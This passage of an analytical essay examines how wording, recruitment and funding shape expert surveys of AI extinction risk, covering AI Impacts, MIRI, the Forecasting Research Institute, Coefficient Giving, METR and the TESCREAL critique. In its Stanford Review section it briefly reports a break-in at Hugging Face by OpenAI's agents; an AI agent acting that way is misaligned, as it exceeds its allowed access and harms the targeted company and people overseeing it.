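Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the 2023 survey. Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some AI researchers thought these ties had shaped the questions. The paper's acknowledgments name many people, including Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

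Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task. He is an example of what the formula describes, a critic of the survey's outlook who is missing from its results because of his opinion. Few others seem to have quit halfway, since 95% of the responses were complete, but that figure may not include people who gave up on the first page.

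Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey but regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen, and said that such vague ideas draw attention away from urgent present-day problems.

Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. She responded to the charge of belonging to effective altruism by saying, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." She also said that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that beliefs at AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". This is some evidence that she takes the opposing arguments seriously. But a fair-minded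 researcher can still write a leading question, so it's more useful to look at how much the questions affected the answers.

Sandkühler and colleagues tested the effect of wording by giving random groups different versions of some questions. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, and gave a median of 5%. Another estimated the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%, even though this event is narrower. Mentioning loss of control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. The medians for academics and industry staff were the same, so wording affected this figure more than respondents' employers did.

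Other changes of wording had larger effects. Respondents asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task implied a wait of 17 years. Those asked for the probability that this would happen by certain dates implied a wait of 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation rather than every task, the forecast date moved from 2047 to 2116.

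One experiment bears directly on the dispute between the camps. The organisers asked how much priority society should give to AI safety research. All respondents saw examples of such research that mentioned existential risks, and for some the examples also included work on biased AI models. Adding bias did not significantly change the answers, and 70% of respondents across both versions wanted safety research to have more priority.

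The units in which people answer may matter most. In a related study of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Sandkühler and colleagues concede that a similar effect might apply to AI researchers, though they expect quantitative training to reduce it. A sponsor could therefore influence the results through the choice of answer format. However, many people who aren't effective altruists and have no interest in extinction also ask for percentages.

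### Two surveys with different guest lists

Two small surveys from 2021 invited only people who work on existential risk. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, sent one of them to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, and 44 replied. On average, they gave a 40% chance (median 30%) that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted.

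The other survey went to a wider range of institutes, but not to OpenAI or DeepMind, and 75 people replied. Their average probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. The question covered deliberate misuse as well as AI systems that go wrong, which should make their figures higher than the first group's.

Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 worked at MIRI in the first survey and 1 of 43 in the second. The MIRI respondents were far more pessimistic than everyone else, averaging 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged about 21%.

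MIRI's staff made up 15% of the people invited to the first survey and 19% of those who replied and named an employer, so their share of the responses came mostly from who was invited. They don't account for most of the gap between the surveys, because removing all five would lower the first survey's average from 40% to about 35%, still 12 points above the other. Some of the 17 people who gave no employer may also have worked at MIRI, but they averaged 45%, well below the five known MIRI staff, so it's unlikely that many of them did.

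The organisers suggested other explanations. The first survey asked respondents to write in a probability, while the second had them choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. The first survey's organiser had also been arguing publicly that the risk was high, so respondents may have wanted to agree with him.

MIRI and OpenAI are a rare case in which experts on the same subject gave very different answers depending on where they worked, although selection alone could explain the difference.

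### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute relied on applications rather than a mailing list when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on threats to humanity and the others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. The tournament's report counts 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. That leaves 89 superforecasters. (Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the two totals the other way round, but the list of specialisms adds up to 80.)

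The organisers looked for experts by contacting organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research labs at universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history, with a third person to settle disagreements, and the organisers offered places to those who seemed most expert.

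This process favoured people who already cared about extinction. The sample "drew heavily" from the effective altruism community, according to a passage of the report quoted in a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, against 11%. According to the report, the people who signed up can't be considered representative of experts in their fields.

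Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Because nobody would be alive to receive a prize for correctly forecasting extinction in 2100, they also rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
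|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last row shows a roughly eightfold gap between AI specialists and superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

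Recruitment through effective altruism could account for a lot of this gap. Suppose that 42 of 100 experts have been to a meetup, and that all 42 gave extinction a probability above 6%. The median would be 6% if only 8 of the other 58 did the same, and the remaining 50 could have given answers as low as the superforecasters'. That is the worst case, and going to one meetup doesn't mean someone shares the movement's views. But the median may still be a poor guide to what experts outside the movement think.

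The answers on nuclear war suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Nuclear experts gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. Toby Ord, a philosopher and leading effective altruist, had put the existential risk from nuclear war over roughly the same period at 0.1%. If the experts had simply absorbed effective altruists' opinions, their estimate should have been lower. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for others. People who choose to study a threat full time may be more inclined than most to see the world as fragile, whoever funds them.

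Dropouts changed the sample again. According to a commenter on the institute's announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that humanity might end this century. This is a guess, but a dropout rate that high could have produced such a skew. Some participants may also have been mislabelled as superforecasters, since at least one said afterwards that the organisers seemed to have counted them as one by mistake.

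The groups disagreed much less about how to allocate resources. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, or $50 billion among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that the superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk at the end of the tournament. A critic who attributes the experts' priorities to effective altruism has to explain why the superforecasters, who had far fewer ties to the movement, mostly put AI first too. But participants chose only among large catastrophes, so their answers don't show how either group would rank AI-driven extinction against discrimination or fraud.

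The institute later tried a more intensive discussion, which its research director, Ezra Karger, describes in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It chose 22 people, about half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments, but their views converged very little. Participants also said how they would react to the most informative events that might happen by 2030. Learning the answer to the best single question would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

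If discussion doesn't bring experts' estimates closer together, a panel's average depends largely on who is recruited. Ten people at 25% and ten at 0.1% average about 13%, while fifteen at 25% and five at 0.1% average about 19%. Both panels could be made up of sincere, well-informed experts who had heard every argument. The two groups were closer when estimating the chance of extinction or a similarly disastrous outcome from AI within 1,000 years. The worried group put it at 40% and the sceptics at 30%, which suggests that much of their disagreement was about when the danger will arrive.

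### How accurate the tournament's experts were

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from an existential risk tournament on the 38 of 172 questions whose outcomes were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue.

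Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
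| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

We can judge from how a group was selected whether it represents its field, but an unrepresentative group can still be right. A government official who threw out the experts' forecasts in 2022 because so many of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups would have kept the worse set of predictions about AI. Perhaps the experts were right because they had watched AI closely, which is also how many of them came to meet effective altruists.

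The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters about AI but less accurate about hydrogen and carbon removal. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. So the experts' advantage on AI could partly come from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI but not for hydrogen.

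We can't tell from this whose extinction forecast is closer to the truth. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Someone can predict test scores correctly and still be wrong about whether a powerful AI would want to harm anyone. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

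The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to longitudinal panels, which question the same experts repeatedly, including one on AI progress. These panels can show whether results change because people change their minds or because people leave. If the organisers also record each member's job and funding, they can see whether opinions change after a new job or grant. But repeating the questions doesn't correct for biased recruitment. A panel that found 42% of its experts through one movement would carry that imbalance into every later round, and a dropout rate like the tournament's could make it worse. The institute invites readers of its newsletter to fund its work, so it matters who those funders are, as it did for AI Impacts.

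## Grant, investment and advocacy money behind rival risk agendas

AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute, which produced much of the evidence on how experts rate extinction risk, have both received money from Coefficient Giving. The survey organisers didn't ask respondents who funds them. Grant announcements, tax filings and campaign disclosures name many funders and recipients, but they don't include what the recipients believe or what they believed before they received the money.

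### What Coefficient Giving spends, and why

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, holds the money, and Coefficient Giving researches and recommends grants. In July 2026 Observer put Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion and the couple's total giving at more than $5 billion.

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may resist it, will get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

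The largest grant, up to $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, and that Coefficient Giving will be its only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise money elsewhere later, but until then a researcher there who upset Coefficient Giving would have no other donor to turn to. Resolution says it will also use the grant to look for evidence that alignment is hard, but alignment would look important whether or not it found any.

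Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provide a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy. It also estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion a year, is about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy was in 2024. That implies a total of $450–750 million for AI safety, and $168 million would be 22–37% of it. The $168 million and the implied total may not cover the same work, but they suggest a dominant funder, though not the only one.

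Coefficient Giving now gives AI and global health sums of the same order. Zachary Robinson's reply to critics, that global health gets much more of effective altruism's money than AI does, is therefore less true of Coefficient Giving than it used to be. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced in July that Coefficient Giving had committed the $1 billion. GiveWell directs money to cost-effective health programmes, and Coefficient Giving funds other global health grantees as well.

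Alexander Berger, the chief executive, and his colleague Emily Oehlsen explain this spending in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They write that the organisation began funding AI safety in 2015 and estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. They think companies have weak commercial incentives to prevent the worst outcomes, so philanthropists should pay for that work. Moskovitz did not invest in Anthropic until 2021, so the investment can't explain why he started funding AI safety, though it could affect what he funds now.

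Researchers on present-day harms have good reason to see Coefficient Giving as an opponent on some policies. Berger and Oehlsen write that they often find proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms "overly restrictive" and are typically sceptical of rules that would do little about worst-case risks. They also say that Coefficient Giving funds people who disagree with it. One grantee found that language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens, while another found that the models then available added little to the risk of a biological attack. Coefficient Giving also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that challenged the funder's thinking on AI risk.

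Both examples show that Coefficient Giving tolerates disagreement about how large an extreme risk is. An expert can argue that an AI-designed plague is unlikely and still work on plagues. Neither example shows that the funder supports people who disagree with it about which questions to study, such as someone who thinks discrimination matters more than plagues.

### How grants build a field

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, identifies four ways the AI safety community's ideas spread: online community-building (career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Coefficient Giving has funded work of all four kinds through grants to training programmes, Epoch AI and Redwood, and through its essay contest.

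These mechanisms can reinforce each other. A student might read a forecast on a forum, take an online course, win a fellowship, and write a paper with a mentor who helped produce the forecast. By then, most of the people whose opinion she values may agree that extinction is the main risk. This can happen without bribery. Graduate students in any academic discipline go through something similar, though a discipline usually has many more funders.

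Coefficient Giving supports two large parts of this pipeline. By its own figures, BlueDot Impact's courses have trained more than 4,500 people. The other, ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. MATS cannot take credit for all of them, because its applicants already want such jobs. If 70% of the applicants it narrowly rejected also ended up in the field, MATS would have changed the careers of about one in ten of those it accepted.

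The ideas also came before most of the money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace them to MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Its staff turned to the dangers in 2005, when it had only a small group of private donors. Campos and Schiff find that a shared culture of transhumanism, "rationalism" and utilitarian ethics then shaped the field, and they partly attribute the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" to this culture. Critics of the ideology make a separate argument that does not depend on who funds the field.

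The AI safety community's separation from universities could also make its funders more important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and so left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Unlike a tenured professor, a researcher at a nonprofit with one donor can't be sure of keeping her salary if she changes her mind about extinction risk. But an independent institute can also study questions that a university department would consider too strange.

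In the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes an AI safety community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency. Her account fits much of what funders have paid for, but AI systems have also become far more capable since 2024. People inside and outside the community have become more worried, so some of the increase can be explained without grants.

### The fellows in Washington

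Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and spent nearly $3 million on the first cohort. Three senators who led work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow covering AI or biosecurity.

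US law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and other groups also pay them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, objected that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a specific policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation and privacy, and promote licences for advanced AI that only the biggest companies could easily obtain.

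Politico documented ties between Open Philanthropy and both OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. An Open Philanthropy programme officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, that the officer had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that licensing would put the heaviest costs on the largest companies. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to charity.

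AI companies disagreed about licensing, which complicates the idea that it was meant to enrich them. Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to adopt licences, but Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Clark co-founded Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

The report's stronger evidence is about how fellows were selected. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 described the fellowship as open to people who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophes and in the long-run effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Applicants could share the funder's interest without holding a particular opinion, but few people take an interest in global catastrophes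 that they think will never happen.

Politico found no fellow whose views had changed and no bill that a fellow had altered. Two senators' offices gave the usual response that the senators make their own decisions. The closest thing to evidence of influence was Senator Mitt Romney's statement that witness testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The witnesses included a researcher at RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funds. The testimony probably reinforced a fear Romney already had.

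### Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and METR

In September 2026, Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of having a compromised safety evaluator in METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own and reviews companies' arguments about safety. Protos reported in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* that his post drew nearly 5 million views on X, but said it had not evaluated the claims.

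Bass argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, and that METR evaluates Anthropic. If so, a fall in Anthropic's value would make METR's backers poorer, giving METR a reason to be lenient. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares | He took part in the 2021 investment and says he did | Documented |
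| A charity now holds them | Moskovitz says they are "entirely in our foundation"; Good Ventures' latest tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name | Acknowledged, but not itemised |
| The charity's money reaches METR | Protos gives no grant or amount; METR's donors include pooled funds | Not established in detail |
| METR favours Anthropic as a result | METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's work | Inference |

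The tax filing doesn't resolve this because it names hundreds of public stocks but lists private holdings only in generic groups. The size of the stake is also uncertain. Protos cites a Forbes estimate of up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. World Journal's *稱找第三方評鑑風險 X用戶：Anthropic自導自演AI末日論*, a Chinese-language account of the same accusation, gives $770 million, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

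Moskovitz replied that he gets "no personal benefit" from the shares, and Berger said they did not go to Coefficient Giving. Both replies are consistent with the documents, but they answer the charge of personal enrichment better than that of dependence. If a foundation holds billions of dollars of one company's shares, its future grants depend on that company even if nobody profits personally, and a programme officer might feel this without discussing it.

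METR defends itself by saying that it takes no money from the companies it assesses, and its founder, Barnes, wrote that it had never accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. Its listed donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a group of donors housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Protos annualises this to $142 million, but that isn't a yearly budget, because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

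METR has also publicly criticized Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. More recently, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

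A captured evaluator would probably not point out a miscounted survey, although it might do so to look independent while approving the conclusion. Testing this would require comparing METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of OpenAI and Google on similar evidence. If Bass is right, METR should be more lenient with Anthropic.

METR depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, which they provide free along with computing credits. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR has dealt with its dependence on company funding but not on access. Terms announced in October 2026 reduce that problem at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company gave up its right to block METR's publications and can only request narrow redactions, which METR may discuss publicly. But Anthropic still chose to let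 METR in, and other evaluators, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Bass also said that the money pays for alarming journalism through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. These transfers are public. Protos found two Coefficient Giving awards worth $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. The centre says in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work. A reader could check this by comparing the fellows' articles with those of their colleagues in the same newsrooms.

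### The Stanford Review's network

In October 2026, the Stanford Review, a student publication, made the broader accusation that effective altruists had planned a campaign for a government-mandated AI slowdown, exploiting the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its evidence included METR and Redwood's investigation of the break-in, two nonprofits' support for an open letter from 1,300 AI company employees, the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace.

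The Review reports that Longview Philanthropy received $17.9 million from a fund of the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, and that Page Hedley, who leads one of the two nonprofits, was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in 2022, so the money arrived well before Hedley did and is weak evidence about the letter. The Review also says that Coefficient Giving provides most of the Forecasting Research Institute's funding, and Hedley advises the institute. That tie is more relevant, but it isn't a payment for the letter.

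Another claim links Steven Adler, Hedley's colleague, to Anthropic through his donation to a political committee called Jobs and Democracy. According to the Review, most of the committee's funds come from a group that Anthropic primarily finances. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that Anthropic earmarked its $20 million so that the group could not use it to influence federal elections. The money could still free up the group's other funds for elections, but Adler's donation to the committee does not show that he received anything from Anthropic.

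Most of the remaining links aren't financial. The Review lists who has an account on the Effective Altruism Forum, who married whom, and which founder once dated Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend. The same method would link the Review itself to the AI safety movement, because Peter Thiel co-founded it, and Campos and Schiff name him as MIRI's lead donor and the first investor in DeepMind. That link wouldn't show that the Review's student editors work for the movement.

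The evidence of coordination is better. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, and the general counsel of Encode AI, the letter's other backer, shared the announcement within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently arranged the interview in advance, and some allies may have known beforehand too. People who resign in protest often plan publicity this way so that the protest is heard. This shows that people worried about AI organise, but not that anyone paid them to hold their views.

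The Review says there is reason to ask whether safety is "merely an instrument" for the network's ultimate motives, but it never says what those motives are or what interest the slowdown would serve. Lawmakers also had an obvious reason to introduce bills in July 2026, because AI agents had just attacked a real company.

### Foundations concerned with present-day harms

Funding for research on AI bias and accountability has received less scrutiny than funding for work on extinction risk. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, put $10 million into the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, according to Observer. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and several foundations joined him in supporting research on bias and accountability. Hoffman also invests in many technology companies, as do many of the people who fund work on extinction risk.

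The largest recent effort is Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of foundations including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M* reports that its programme areas exclude technical AI safety. Its first grants total $18 million, while Coefficient Giving committed almost 20 times as much to AI safety in August 2026 alone. This supports Raji's complaint that the researchers she sides with have far less money. But the comparison leaves out universities and government research councils, which also fund work on fairness and privacy.

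Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, advises applicants to frame their projects around democracy, education, the humanities, labour or security rather than technical safety. A researcher who followed this advice might describe the same project differently to different funders while ranking the risks exactly as before. The advice doesn't show how many applicants do this, but Coefficient Giving's applicants face the same temptation. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, publishes his policy priorities. They include speed limits and off-switches for AI, so his applicants also know which policies he favours.

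These foundations have bought shares in Anthropic too. *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that the Ford Foundation bought $5 million worth in March 2024 and that Omidyar Network announced a purchase of about 50,000 shares the same year. If Moskovitz's stake raises doubts about METR, Ford's raises similar doubts about the discrimination researchers it supports, though Moskovitz's stake is probably far larger and his incentive therefore stronger. The purchases don't show what a grantee concluded in either case. These foundations also support people who campaign for stricter rules on bias or copyright, and such rules would probably cost Anthropic money.

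Philanthropy from people who play down AI's dangers can be harder to trace. Observer reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, gave $126 million through their foundation in 2024, including about $82 million to a donor-advised fund, which lets donors pass money on to charities later. The fund's public filings do not show where the Huangs' money went. The couple has also donated computing capacity worth $108.3 million to universities and nonprofits. A scientist who relies on that capacity has as clear a tie to Huang as a Redwood researcher has to Moskovitz.

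### Political committees on both sides

In the United States, a super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on campaign advertising but must disclose its donors. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, can keep its donors secret and still give money to a super PAC.

Leading the Future is a super PAC that favours light regulation of AI. Transformer names its backers as the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway have given to the super PAC's affiliates. The search company Perplexity, which may not spend on elections because it is a government contractor, gave $100,000 through a separate entity. Brockman says he gives in a personal capacity, but his fortune depends largely on OpenAI. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterm elections.

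Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, funds three super PACs. Anthropic, its only publicly disclosed donor, earmarked its money for other purposes, so Transformer calculates that at least $5.5 million for the super PACs came from anonymous donors, although the group lists accountability and transparency as its top issue. Six people, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also gave to the super PACs directly and so appear in the filings.

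Critics could see Anthropic's $20 million as an investment in rules that suit it. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks has accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", but he thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say. Sacks and Albergotti could both be right, since people who sincerely fear a technology might also prefer regulations that their own company can afford.

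The largest disclosed individual donor to Public First Action's committees was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, especially that of Leading the Future. He donated because of a view he already held, so the donation is evidence of how strongly he holds it. Disclosures of political donations are therefore more useful for learning what experts already believe than for learning whose money influenced those beliefs.

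### More papers without changed minds

Grants can change what a field appears to believe without changing any expert's ranking of risks. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers rank extinction first and that each researcher publishes one paper a year, so those 10 write 10% of the papers. A foundation then pays for assistants and computing time that let those 10 publish three papers each a year, which raises their share to 25% (30 of 120). A journalist who judges expert opinion by counting papers would conclude that the field had become much more worried about extinction, although nobody had changed their mind.

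Grant records are good evidence for this kind of effect because they show which work a funder made possible and which researchers have a funder to please. They can't show that a grant changed anyone's ranking without a record of what the same person thought before it. Such records are rare and mostly cover famous people who had already written about AI, like Amodei in 2013. A young fellow who published nothing before her first grant may have no earlier ranking to compare.

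## The TESCREAL critique of longtermist money

The Stanford Review tried to explain concern about extinction by mapping who knew whom. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, whose politics are very different from the Review's, had already made a more ambitious case about some of the same people. In *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), they argue that one family of ideologies drives the attempt to build AGI and also produces the warnings that AGI could kill everyone. Gebru is a computer scientist who works on present-day harms. Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist, meaning someone who believes that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

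TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies. The definitions in the table follow Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Central idea | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become something more than human | Julian Huxley |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, guided by free markets | Max More |
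| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and transform history | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Sentient machines and uploaded minds should spread through the universe and rebuild it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill |
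| Longtermism | The long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom |

The part of the argument that concerns money has four steps:

1. The seven ideologies share many members and a history that goes back, through transhumanism, to eugenics.
2. Their adherents include founders and major funders of AI companies.
3. These people's money built both the race to create AGI and the field that warns about it.
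4. The race and the warnings draw attention and resources away from the harms that AI already causes.

One can accept some of these steps and reject others. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, describes the paper's evidence as writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on financial connections, and histories of eugenics and related movements. Such sources can show where ideas came from and who paid for what, but they are much less suited to showing that researchers on discrimination lost money or attention as a result.

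### A shared history

The historical evidence is strong for the movement's leaders. Huxley, a biologist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Bostrom, a philosopher, was an active Extropian in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2003 he wrote the paper that Globaia calls the seed of longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded MIRI and LessWrong, the blog the rationalists gathered around.

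But a few well-connected founders can link groups whose ordinary members have little in common. Goertzel is the only Cosmist Globaia names, and effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that effective altruists often accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Gebru and Torres didn't survey members, so we don't know how many hold the whole set of beliefs.

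The same gap weakens the claim that eugenicists' prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. Globaia cites messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence, and a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed others, among the existential risks. These texts are damning evidence about the people who wrote them, but they are weak evidence about the views of an engineer who joined OpenAI in 2024.

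Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a metric for scoring people, partly by IQ. According to Globaia, people working on AI got the highest scores, while people working on poverty or climate change got low scores. Globaia describes only a test, but if the centre had used such scores to decide whom to help, it would have been selecting people by the cause they worked on.

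### Who paid for what

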